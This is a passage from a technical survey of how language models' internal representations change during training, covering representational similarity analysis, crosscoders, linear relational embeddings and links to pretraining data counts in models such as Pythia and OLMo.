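The first step is to compute the distance between every pair of words at each checkpoint. The second is to write down the distances a hypothesis predicts. Here the hypothesis is that the model arranges words by part of speech, so the predicted distance is 0 between two nouns or two verbs, and 1 between a noun and a verb.

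| Pair | A | B | C | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 5.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| eat–sleep | 1.41 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0 |
| cat–eat | 2.24 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 1 |
| cat–sleep | 3.61 | 5.39 | 5.39 | 1 |
| dog–eat | 3.16 | 5.83 | 5.83 | 1 |
| dog–sleep | 2.83 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1 |

The last step is to correlate two columns, commonly with Kendall's τ, which uses only the order of the distances. It compares each pair of rows that have different values in the hypothesis column, such as cat–dog and cat–eat. The rows agree if the word pair that is closer in the hypothesis is also closer in the model, and disagree if it is farther apart. Of the eight comparisons, four agree and four disagree at checkpoint A, so τ is 0. At checkpoint B, all eight agree.

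Even so, τ at checkpoint B is only 0.73. The version of τ that allows for ties divides agreements minus disagreements by √(8 × 15), because the hypothesis ranks 8 of the 15 comparisons and the model ranks all 15. τ therefore can't reach 1 when a yes-or-no hypothesis is compared with continuous distances. This makes correlations with simple hypotheses more useful for comparing checkpoints than for measuring how well the model has learned grammar.

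We can also correlate two checkpoints with each other. The correlation between A and B is −0.07, so the arrangement changed almost completely. The correlation between B and C is exactly 1, because C is B rotated by 90 degrees. Yet all four words moved farther between B and C than between A and B.

Moving "cat" changes three of the six distances at once, so the distances aren't independent observations. A significance test that assumes independence will give p-values that are too small. A safer test shuffles the words' labels many times and recomputes τ each time.

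### How the vocabularies of Pythia and OLMo settle

Papadimitriou and Prince applied this method to 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B (every third one released). They compared both the input embeddings and the readout with three kinds of hypothesis.

For meaning, they used human ratings of word pairs from WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, keeping only pairs in which both words are single tokens. For grammar, they set the distance between two words to 0 if the words shared a part of speech, a Wiktionary tag such as "transitive" or "informal", or a class in VerbNet, a database that groups verbs by the sentence patterns they allow. As a baseline, they used groups of random words that matched VerbNet's classes in number and size. For frequency, the distance was the difference between two words' ranks in a frequency list, or between their raw counts.

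The two researchers measured distances in the model by ranking the coordinates within each vector and comparing the rankings (Spearman distance). Language models often have a few oversized coordinates that dominate ordinary distances while hardly affecting the output, and ranking reduces their weight. But ranks depend on the axes, so a pure rotation like the one from B to C could register as a change. The researchers repeated the comparisons with human ratings using cosine and Euclidean distance, which rotation does not change, and got nearly identical results. They did not repeat the grammar and frequency comparisons with these measures.

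The correlation with SimLex came close to its final level within 10,000 steps, or about 7% of training. Correlations with the three grammatical hypotheses peaked at around 15% of training and then settled somewhat lower. A combined hypothesis, in which words are closest if they share both a part of speech and a Wiktionary tag, fitted better than any single one and kept improving for longer. OLMo behaved much like Pythia, except that its correlation with part of speech kept rising after Pythia's had peaked. This difference, for which Papadimitriou and Prince have no explanation, suggests that the early grammatical peak may not be general.

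They also measured similarity and relatedness separately. "Car" and "truck" are similar, while "car" and "road" are related but not alike. At the end of training, Pythia's embeddings correlated at 0.56 with human ratings of similar pairs and at only 0.21 with ratings of related pairs. For GloVe, an older set of word vectors computed from co-occurrence counts, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. Related words such as "car" and "road" often appear near each other, so Pythia's low correlation for related pairs suggests that its embeddings depend on more than which words occur together.

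The hundred most common words reached their final arrangement well before the next hundred. But when Papadimitriou and Prince plotted the change against the expected number of times each word had appeared in training, rarer words changed more per occurrence. This may be because common words appear thousands more times after they have settled, when they have little left to change, rather than because the model learns more from a sentence with a rare word. The number of occurrences is an estimate, since the researchers counted words in C4, a public web corpus, rather than in the models' own training text.

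Rarer words keep measurable traces of their random start. For nouns, verbs and other words with a specific meaning, the correlation between the starting and final arrangements was above 0.1. A small part of the apparent structure in the finished embeddings therefore comes from the random start rather than the corpus.

The embeddings kept moving after the grammatical peak. Papadimitriou and Prince measured how far 1,000 random tokens were from their final vectors and found substantial movement after step 20,000. To see what changed, they subtracted the table of distances between tokens at step 20,000 from the table at step 142,000. The pairs whose distance shrank most, by up to 0.476, were mostly uncommon technical nouns and their plurals, such as "neutrino" and "neutrinos" or "diode" and "diodes". The pairs that moved apart, by at most 0.176, were typically a common word and a fragment, such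 as "of" and "teasp".

Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that a rare noun's embedding moves toward that of its plural as a side effect of the model learning what the noun means. Common nouns may have gone through the same process before step 20,000, in which case rare nouns would be changing in the ordinary way, only later. The embeddings also became more sensitive to frequency throughout training, as their correlation with frequency rank rose steadily, though their correlation with raw counts went up and down.

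The study's main limitation is that it cannot separate frequency from other properties, such as grammatical function. This limitation also applies to these late changes, because the technical nouns are rare too. Separating frequency from the other properties would require an experiment on the training data.

### How a crosscoder works

RSA can only find structure that someone has already written down as a table of distances. It also treats each word as having one vector, which isn't true of hidden states. A newer tool, the crosscoder, looks for structure in hidden states without a hypothesis and tracks it across checkpoints.

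The crosscoder builds on the sparse autoencoder, which describes each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on plural nouns and another on the names of months. A researcher could fit a separate autoencoder to every checkpoint, but feature 512 in one dictionary would have no connection with feature 512 in the next. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in October 2024 to avoid this problem when comparing layers or models, and other groups then applied it to checkpoints.

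A crosscoder reads the hidden states for the same token at all the chosen checkpoints and computes a single list of feature activations, called the code:

f = σ(Σ E_c h_c + b)

Here h_c is the hidden state at checkpoint c, E_c is an encoder matrix for that checkpoint, b is a constant vector, and σ sets negative or weak values to zero. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder D_c, which tries to rebuild the hidden state from the shared code:

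ĥ_c = D_c f + b_c

Fitting minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features:

Σ ‖h_c − ĥ_c‖² + λ Σ Σ f_i ‖D_c,i‖

where D_c,i is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c, ‖D_c,i‖ is the length of that direction, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sums run over checkpoints and, in the penalty, over features too. If a feature doesn't help to rebuild the hidden states at some checkpoint, the penalty pushes its decoder there towards zero.

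Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on the word "keys", and its decoder has these values:

| Checkpoint | Decoder | Length | Contribution to the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 512 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| step 2,000 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| step 143,000 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 2) |

The feature appeared between steps 512 and 2,000 and later doubled in strength. Its direction also turned by 37 degrees, but it counts as the same feature because it is active on the same text. Decoder lengths can be compared across checkpoints only within a single feature because, as He and colleagues point out, multiplying a feature's activations by ten and dividing its decoders by ten would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

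Decoder length gives a date but doesn't show whether the feature matters for the output. To test this, researchers remove the feature's contribution from the hidden state and let the model finish its prediction. Bayazit and colleagues score each prediction as

m = ln p(wrong) − ln p(correct)

and define the feature's indirect effect as m after the removal minus m before it. If the model gave "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.3, m was −0.69. If removing the plural feature makes both 0.45, m becomes 0, and the indirect effect is 0.69. A positive value means the feature had been helping the correct answer.

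Removing tens of thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so Ge's and Bayazit's groups both use gradients to estimate the effect of removing each one. They average the gradients over ten strengths of the feature between zero and its actual activation. This gives approximate effects for all the features at once.

### When features appear in Pythia

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, taking all 20 before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. They used the middle layers of the 160-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models, and 800 million tokens of text. The largest dictionary for the small model had 98,304 features, and the one for the large model had 32,768.

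Most features fell into two groups. Some existed in the random model at step 0, weakened abruptly and recovered around step 128, and then faded. The others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later times. Once formed, most of these remained for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

Few such features existed while the loss was falling fastest. Ge and colleagues found that the gap between the model's predictions and the actual frequencies of single tokens and two-token sequences closed quickly in this period. They conclude that the model learns these simple frequencies before it develops features for more specific patterns.

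In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated sequence, by recognising that "A B" occurred earlier and predicting B after the next A, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. To test whether complex features generally appear later, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate 100 features from the small model for complexity. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the features' peak times, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in those times.

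The group also checked whether decoder length is a fair measure of a feature's strength. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the model's hidden state alone whether a feature was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with decoder length, so features with longer decoders tended to be easier to detect. However, the probes' labels came from the crosscoder itself, so this is a consistency check and not independent evidence that the features are real.

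For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns came first, followed by features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Three different features were the most important at different points in training, although the task stayed the same. Removing a few tens of features disrupted the model's subject-verb agreement, and keeping only those features restored it, while random features had far less effect. In a harder task, choosing the right one of two names, removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

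The two groups of features also appeared in Pythia models with other random seeds, in a crosscoder fitted to educational web pages, and in Stanford's reproduction of GPT-2. The GPT-2 model was trained on a different corpus, but its second group also started to rise near step 1,000, so the timing is unlikely to depend on particular documents in Pythia's training data at that point.

### Subject–verb agreement in three models

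Bayazit and colleagues used only two or three checkpoints per crosscoder and focused on one skill. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. For each model, they fitted dictionaries of 16,384 features to the middle layer, using 400 million tokens from the model's training corpus or, for BLOOM, from a similar one.

Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. It then stayed level until the end. To show where in training each feature mattered, the researchers divided its indirect effect at one checkpoint by the sum of its effects at all of them, ignoring signs. They call this the relative indirect effect. These are some of the features they found in Pythia:

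| Feature is active on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| the fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", alone or inside a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The features that mattered most responded to particular words and endings early in training, and to whole grammatical classes later. This change continued after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy had stopped rising, so a researcher looking only at test scores would have missed it.

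The descriptions in the table are less reliable than the numbers. The researchers labelled the features themselves by reading the text on which each feature was most active, without seeing the relative effects. They labelled only about ten features per checkpoint, and some of the strongest had no recognisable meaning.

Early in BLOOM's training, features were often specific to one language. At 6 billion tokens, for instance, one feature detected main verbs only in English. By 341 billion tokens, languages written in the Latin alphabet shared many more of their top ten agreement features. Hindi shared fewer, and most of those responded to punctuation or brackets.

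Bayazit and colleagues tested the relative indirect effect by removing the top ten features for each type of sentence. In Pythia, it had a correlation of 0.945 with the relative damage at two checkpoints, compared with 0.787 for a measure based on decoder length. In OLMo, the average correlations were 0.952 and 0.843. The relative indirect effect had its largest advantage for the earliest pair of Pythia checkpoints, but decoder length did slightly better for OLMo between 4 and 33 billion tokens. So a feature can be present at a checkpoint, with a long decoder, and still contribute little to a given task.

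### Which tool to use, and how each fails

RSA suits questions about a whole vocabulary, such as whether meaning settles before grammar. It needs only the weights and a table of expected distances, which let Papadimitriou and Prince cover 339 checkpoints, and it can compare models whose vectors have different lengths. A crosscoder is better when the question involves context, when nobody knows in advance which patterns to look for, or when the aim is to connect a feature with particular predictions, but it takes more computation. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a data-centre graphics card for three checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. A crosscoder can be fitted without text by using readout weights instead of hidden states, as He and colleagues do.

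RSA results depend on the distance measure, so it is worth repeating the analysis with at least two. RSA also reduces the whole arrangement of embeddings to one number. Pythia's 28,000 whole words and word beginnings form about 392 million pairs, so a correlation over all pairs will barely change if a few hundred nouns move closer to their plurals. A plateau in the correlation shows that the fit to one hypothesis has stopped changing, but the embeddings may still be changing in other ways.

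Widely spaced checkpoints limit both tools. With checkpoints only at steps 0 and 1,000, Ge and colleagues would not have seen the features weaken and recover around step 128. When they refitted a crosscoder to 16 checkpoints instead of 32, they found the same overall pattern but could date the changes less precisely. They could not look for the transition near step 1,000 in OLMo or BLOOM because the released checkpoints start too late. Anyone training a new model can take measurements during the run instead. *TRACE* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) provides software that does this every few hundred steps, though its example is a two-layer model trained on artificial sentences.

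Another weakness of crosscoders is that they track a feature across checkpoints only within a single fit, and a second fit to the same data may produce different features. In *ChronoLens*, which uses crosscoders to study two centuries of parliamentary speech, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) note that separate sparse autoencoders need not find the same features. Bayazit and colleagues ran three fits with different seeds and found that all of them reconstructed the hidden states well, but this doesn't show that the fits found the same features. A claim about a single feature is more convincing if several fits contain a similar feature that is active on the same text and has a similar date.

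A crosscoder may also split one feature into several. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long repeated passages, each present during a different stretch of training. The model had much the same feature throughout, but if the three are counted separately, it seems to have twice lost a feature and gained a new one. Larger dictionaries produced more of these splits.

The penalty term can make a feature look absent when it is only weak. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared a base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most were also present in the base model. In some cases the penalty had shrunk the base model's decoder to zero, and in others a different combination of features represented the same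 concept. A variant called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising all of them, largely avoided both problems. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that features exclusive to one model tend to activate on many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

The same error could make a feature that is weak at an early checkpoint seem to appear later in training than it did. Bayazit and colleagues used the standard penalty, and their relative indirect effect doesn't remove the error, because a decoder that the penalty has shrunk to zero also gives an effect of zero. The penalty that Ge and colleagues used levels off for strong features, which should make the error smaller.

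Neither tool identifies the data responsible for a change. Pythia trained on about 256 billion tokens between step 20,000, when "neutrino" and "neutrinos" were still some way apart, and step 142,000. RSA uses none of that text. A crosscoder produces passages on which a feature is active, but these are not necessarily the feature's source. Ge and colleagues took their passages from SlimPajama, while Pythia trained on the Pile, a different collection. Even a passage from the training corpus shows only what the feature responds to now, and the model may have learned that response from other text.

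## Relating representations to counts in the training corpus

To connect a change in the vectors with the text, a researcher needs a measure of the representation at each checkpoint and a count of something in the text the model had trained on by then. In their trivia study, Biderman and colleagues compared such counts with accuracy. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared them with a property of the hidden states and found that the more often the names in a kind of fact had occurred together, the more likely the model was to get from one name to the other by a linear calculation.

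### Counting in documents and in batches

The easiest way to count is with a search index of the whole corpus. What's in My Big Data?, an index that Merullo and colleagues used, can count the documents that contain both "Miles Davis" and "trumpet". But it gives only one total for the whole corpus, and models don't train on whole documents. For OLMo, Groeneveld and colleagues joined the documents, cut the resulting text into sequences of 2,048 tokens, and shuffled the sequences. The model processes each sequence separately, so a name in one can't help it predict a word in another.

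A batch count uses the data order to rebuild the training sequences and counts a co-occurrence whenever both names appear in the same sequence. The two methods can disagree in either direction:

| Text | Document count | Batch count |
|---|---|---|
| A biography of 3,000 tokens with "Miles Davis" only at the beginning and "trumpet" only at the end, cut at token 2,048 | 1 | 0 |
| The end of an article about Miles Davis and the start of an advert for a trumpet, joined in one sequence | 0 | 1 |
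| A short biography with both names, which the model trains on twice | 1 | 2 |

The problem with the advert can arise in real training. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) describes the usual baseline, in which training code fills each sequence with documents picked at random from the whole corpus. Batch counts then include pairs of names that no author put together. Repeated text is also common. The Pile without near-duplicates has 207 billion tokens, so the Pythia models trained on that version went through it about one and a half times.

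Merullo and colleagues wrote Batch Search, a tool for batch counting. It took about a day on 900 processors to find some 10,000 terms in roughly 2 trillion tokens. For the finished OLMo model, the tool's co-occurrence counts had a correlation of 0.99 with the document counts. The batch counts were slightly lower (the slope was 0.94) because many documents are longer than a sequence.

For a finished model, document counts are a reasonable substitute. For an earlier checkpoint, one could multiply them by the share of training completed, since shuffling spreads most pairs fairly evenly over the run. This works for common pairs but not rare ones. A pair that co-occurs 21 times in 2 trillion tokens has an expected count of 0.4 after 41 billion, but the true count might be zero, one or two.

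Even an exact batch count can include text that had no effect. The training code for OLMo 2 ignores the loss on any sequence in which a string of 1 to 13 tokens repeats at least 32 times in a row. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that inserted known documents into an OLMo 2 training run, this filter removed the loss from 43 of the inserted sequences. Two documents were in the batches but gave no gradient.

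Names cause larger errors. "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal, and an article about the team may call it "the Bills" or just "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and things mentioned in English Wikipedia, using its hyperlinks and two language-processing tools, and trained 12 models on the labelled text. Even as they retrieved more passages for each name, at least 97% of those found by label were about the right thing. With string searches, the figure fell to 84% for exact matches of the main name and to 27% when the search ignored capitals and included every known alias. Adding aliases is a common way to avoid missing mentions, but most of the passages this search found were wrong.

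### Linear relational embeddings

The sentence "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" has a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how a model gets from the subject to the object. Let s be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" in one of the middle layers, and let o be the last layer's hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Several layers of complicated, nonlinear computation lie between them. A linear relational embedding (LRE) replaces all of it with

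LRE(s) = βWs + b

where W is a matrix, b is a vector and β is a single number. All three stay the same for every subject in the relation, so the formula that maps Miles Davis to the trumpet should also map Cat Stevens to the guitar.

Hernandez and colleagues calculate W from the model itself. For an example subject i, the Jacobian J_i is a table showing how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. They compute it for eight subjects and take averages:

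W = average of J_i

b = average of (o_i − J_i s_i)

This W usually underestimates how much o changes, and a β above 1 corrects for that.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, β is 1, b is (0, −1), and W leaves the first number unchanged and doubles the second. The readout rows are (1, 0) for "trumpet" and (0, 1) for "guitar", so the first number in the result is the score for "trumpet" and the second is the score for "guitar".

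| Subject | s | Ws + b | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Davis | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | trumpet |
| Cat Stevens | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | guitar |

Hernandez and colleagues use two scores to judge an LRE. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the LRE and the full model predict the same token. The other score, which they call causality, tests whether the LRE can be used to change the model's answer. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they work backwards from the difference between the two results:

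Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o) = W⁻¹(−2, 2) = (−2, 1)

Adding this to (3, 1) gives (1, 2), the vector for Cat Stevens. They replace the original vector in the full model with the edited one and run the remaining layers. The edit succeeds if the model now outputs "guitar", and the causality score is the share of edits that succeed. In a real model, they can't invert W reliably, so they use an approximate inverse that keeps only W's strongest directions.

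A high "causality" score means that changing the vector changes the answer, but it does not mean that any text in the corpus caused the vector to take that form. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim about the data because they could not afford to retrain the models on different text.

Hernandez and colleagues fitted LREs for 47 relations in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. It was low for others, such as the relation between a company and its head, even though they tested only facts the model got right. Faithfulness also dropped sharply when they used the subject's input embedding instead of a middle-layer hidden state, so the linear structure depends on information that the early layers add.

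### How many co-occurrences a linear relation needs

Merullo and colleagues took 25 of these relations, all factual, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, with 10,488 distinct subjects and objects in total. They dropped one relation, the continent of a landmark, from the analysis because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. They fitted LREs in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they used eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training, and counted co-occurrences in the batches up to each checkpoint. GPT-J's exact batches were not available, so they used document counts from the Pile.

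To keep the checkpoints comparable, they fitted each relation's LRE on the same eight examples at every checkpoint, even if the model got some of them wrong. They relied mainly on the causality score because faithfulness can be misleading early in training, when an LRE can very easily imitate a model that gives the same answer for every subject.

The causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects had co-occurred. The correlation was 0.66 with the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 with that of the objects. The researchers counted a score above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear, and looked for the average co-occurrence above which relations reliably reached it:

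| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair | Counted in |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 | batches |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 | documents |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 | batches |

The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, but Merullo and colleagues say that three models are too few to draw conclusions about size.

In OLMo, the thresholds held at every checkpoint, which helps to separate the effect of the count from that of training time. Both grow together, so a rising score for a single relation can't tell us which one matters. Take two relations with invented numbers:

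| Relation | After 41 billion tokens | After 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| common | 1,500 co-occurrences | 73,000 co-occurrences |
| rare | 30 co-occurrences | 1,500 co-occurrences |

Merullo and colleagues found that relations above the threshold already had high scores at the earliest checkpoint. This is closer to what we would expect if only the count mattered, in which case the common relation's early score would match the rare relation's late one. If only training time mattered, the two relations would have similar scores at the same checkpoint.

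They conclude that it doesn't matter when in training the co-occurrences happen. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because OLMo's sequences are shuffled and nearly every pair occurs at a steady rate throughout training. The study shows that some relations reach the threshold early and others late, but not what would happen if a thousand mentions all came in the first week. Common relations also differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency, which is a general problem with comparing checkpoints without changing the data.

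Some relations below the threshold still had good LREs, so reaching it is not a requirement. The count is an average over all the pairs in a relation, so a few very common pairs can raise it a lot. In the corpus used for OLMo 2, for example, "China" appears 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times.

A model can also recall facts without a good LRE. Given five solved examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had co-occurred about 21 times on average. The products of companies, another low-frequency relation, showed a similar gap. Merullo and colleagues don't know how the model recalls these facts. For most relations, though, the two measures were within 11 percentage points of each other on average.

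Co-occurrence is also only a proxy for a statement of the fact, since "France" and "Paris" can appear together in a report about a train strike. Earlier research found it a fairly accurate proxy for factual relations, but it works less well for common-sense relations. Someone can explain what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history", and across eight relations of this kind the correlation with causality was only 0.42.

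A follow-up on a newer model found a weaker link. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted LREs for 28 relations in the finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They compared each LRE's faithfulness with document counts from the model's training text:

| Count | Merullo and colleagues, correlation with causality | Rohweder and colleagues, rank correlation with faithfulness |
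|---|---|---|
| subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| subject | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| object | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The columns aren't directly comparable because Rohweder and colleagues used a different score, a single checkpoint and exact names without aliases. Faithfulness scores also tend to be higher for relations with few possible answers. With only 28 relations, the difference between 0.46 and 0.57 could easily be chance, but the lower figures are still a reason not to treat 0.82 as a general constant.

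The same team found a better predictor that uses no counts. They gave the model a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and made a linear estimate of which words the subject's hidden state would favour. They then checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer to the actual question, such as what the country's capital is. The ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, even though the estimate used no information about the relation. Rohweder and colleagues therefore suggest that a relation is linear when the answer is strongly associated with the subject. Co-occurrence could still play a role, because text that often mentions Paris alongside France could make Paris prominent in the vector for France.

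Their checks also uncovered problems that affect any comparison between counts and LREs. Both scores use only the first token of the answer, and for 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they studied was "University". Two relations about the birth and election years of presidents at first had a perfect faithfulness of 1.0, because the tokenizer put a space before each year and the LRE only had to predict the space. Without a fix for this error, the correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the estimate's top-ranked words were about machining, since CNC is also the abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools. The low score for constellations in OLMo-7B may therefore reflect confusing names as well as rare ones.

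Gottesman and colleagues studied recall instead of linearity, and could match each mention to a training step. They tested their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and counted how often the subject and answer of each question had co-occurred since the previous test. The number of passages containing both predicted accuracy better than the number containing either one, or the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. But the model forgot 5.2% of the facts with over 1,000 co-occurrences, and learned 8% of those with ten or fewer. Among the very frequent facts, those it got right had more often appeared with both names written out, instead of with "he" or "the team", a difference that a plain count doesn't capture.

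*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports another case in which counts explain only part of what a model learns. It measures how much a token for something in a child's surroundings helps a model predict the matching word in speech to the child. Early in training, the benefit was related to how often the two had appeared in the same 512-token sequence. Later improvements were no longer related to these counts.

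If frequent co-occurrence causes linear representations, a corpus needs enough text about each relation for the model to represent that relation linearly. Raising the constellation relation from 21 co-occurrences to OLMo-7B's threshold would take nearly 50 times as much text about stars and their constellations, and a corpus could easily contain enough text about capitals but far too little about stars. Merullo and colleagues also use the link in reverse to estimate, from a trained model, how often a name occurred in its training data.

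### Word frequencies and the phases of training

Other aspects of training depend much less on the choice of corpus. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied the probabilities that models give to ordinary words. These are outputs rather than vectors, but the results indicate how much of a model's behaviour simple counts can explain.

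They tested 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint separately. These included Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, and versions of GPT-2 trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They also trained 18 small models on OpenWebText themselves. Six used the same architecture as Pythia, and the others used Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that do not use attention. They tested the models on words in sentences from a third web corpus, and none of the sentences occurred in the Pile or OpenWebText.

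For each word, Michaelov and colleagues computed three quantities:

- Word frequency, the word's share of the whole corpus, also called its unigram probability.
- Five-word probability, the chance of the word given the four words before it. This is an n-gram probability with n = 5.
- Semantic similarity, the cosine similarity between the word's vector and the average vector of the words before it. The vectors came from fastText, an older method that, like word2vec, gives each word one fixed vector.

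The five-word probability is one count divided by another. If "keys to the cabinet" occurs 20 times and "are" follows it 6 times, the probability of "are" is 0.3. If the five-word phrase never occurs, the method drops the first word, repeats the calculation and multiplies the result by 0.4. If "to the cabinet are" never occurs either, but "are" follows 3 of the 1,000 occurrences of "the cabinet", the estimate is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.00048. This estimate ignores "keys", the word that makes the verb plural.

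At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the three quantities to the logarithm of the model's probability for each word. The weights changed in the same order in every model:

| Phase | Word frequency | Five-word probability | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises sharply to a peak | stays near or slightly below zero | rises |
| 2 | falls | rises sharply | may dip briefly |
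| 3 | settles | settles | settles |

At the end of phase 1, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. They explained less after that, particularly in larger models, but always at least half after the first steps of training. In the 18 models that the researchers trained themselves, the probabilities correlated between models at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards, even when the architectures differed.

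These results extend Ge and colleagues' finding that Pythia matches the frequencies of single tokens and two-token sequences early in training. They also show that a good fit with corpus counts is weak evidence of which corpus a model was trained on. When Michaelov and colleagues swapped the corpora, using OpenWebText counts for the Pythia models and Pile counts for the others, the weights and the overall fit hardly changed.

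The timing of the phases varied, but the amount of text alone did not explain the variation. The models trained on OpenWebText usually went through the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, although each of their steps used a quarter as many tokens.

The choice between these two corpora therefore made little difference to the general course of learning. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself determine the order of the phases. But the Pile and OpenWebText both consist mostly of English, and common words have similar frequencies in most large collections of English text. A corpus of computer code or children's books might give a different result.

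The test also left out most of the words whose frequency depends on the choice of corpus. It used only sentences with no capital letters after the first word, which excluded nearly all names of people, countries and companies. Merullo and colleagues, however, studied almost only names. Two corpora can use "the" and "table" about equally often while one mentions Luxembourg ten times as often as the other.

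### Comparing countries

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found learning phases in a task that does involve names. They asked models questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" and used three quantities to predict the models' answers at each checkpoint: how often each name had occurred in training so far, which name came first in the question, and the true values. To see which quantities mattered, they removed each in turn and measured how much worse the prediction became.

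The study used OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the models tended to choose the name they had seen more often. Then, for a time, they favoured either the first or the last name in the question. For questions about area, only the two largest models went on to use the true values, the 13-billion-parameter model after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

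Accuracy alone would have hidden the first phase, because larger countries also tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation between log area and log frequency is 0.62). A model that always picks the name mentioned more often will therefore often be right. Chan and colleagues also asked which of two things was smaller, because the name mentioned more often is then usually wrong. After 9 billion tokens of training, frequency was the best predictor of the largest model's answers in eight of nine such tasks.

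To test the effect of the data, they also trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on different mixtures of ordinary text and artificial sentences that compare two countries correctly. The early preference for frequent names was the same in all the mixtures, but the later phases depended on the data:

| Share of comparison sentences | After the frequency phase |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | the model favours a position and never learns the task |
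| 0.1% | the model favours a position for a while, then learns the task |
| 1% | the model learns the task directly |

Another experiment used ordinary text chosen to mention all countries about equally often, and the frequency phase became much weaker. When the artificial sentences were balanced too, the phase almost disappeared and the models learned the task sooner.

In these experiments, the composition of the data determined which phases a model went through and how long they lasted, while the order of the phases stayed largely the same. This fits both earlier studies. A corpus may have little effect on the general order of learning and still determine whether a model gets as far as using a particular kind of fact. The experiment with balanced mentions is harder to interpret than the one with different mixtures, because the researchers had to replace some of the text. For example, leaving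 out passages about American politics changes the topics and style of the corpus as well as the number of times it mentions the United States.

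## Checking whether changed representations change outputs

A model's vectors can change without affecting its output. One example is the shared shift that Adam gives to the rows of the vocabulary table. If training adds the same vector u to every readout row, every logit changes by h · u, where h is the hidden state, and softmax gives the same probabilities as before. A hidden state can also contain information, such as whether the subject was plural, that the readout doesn't turn into a higher score for the right word.

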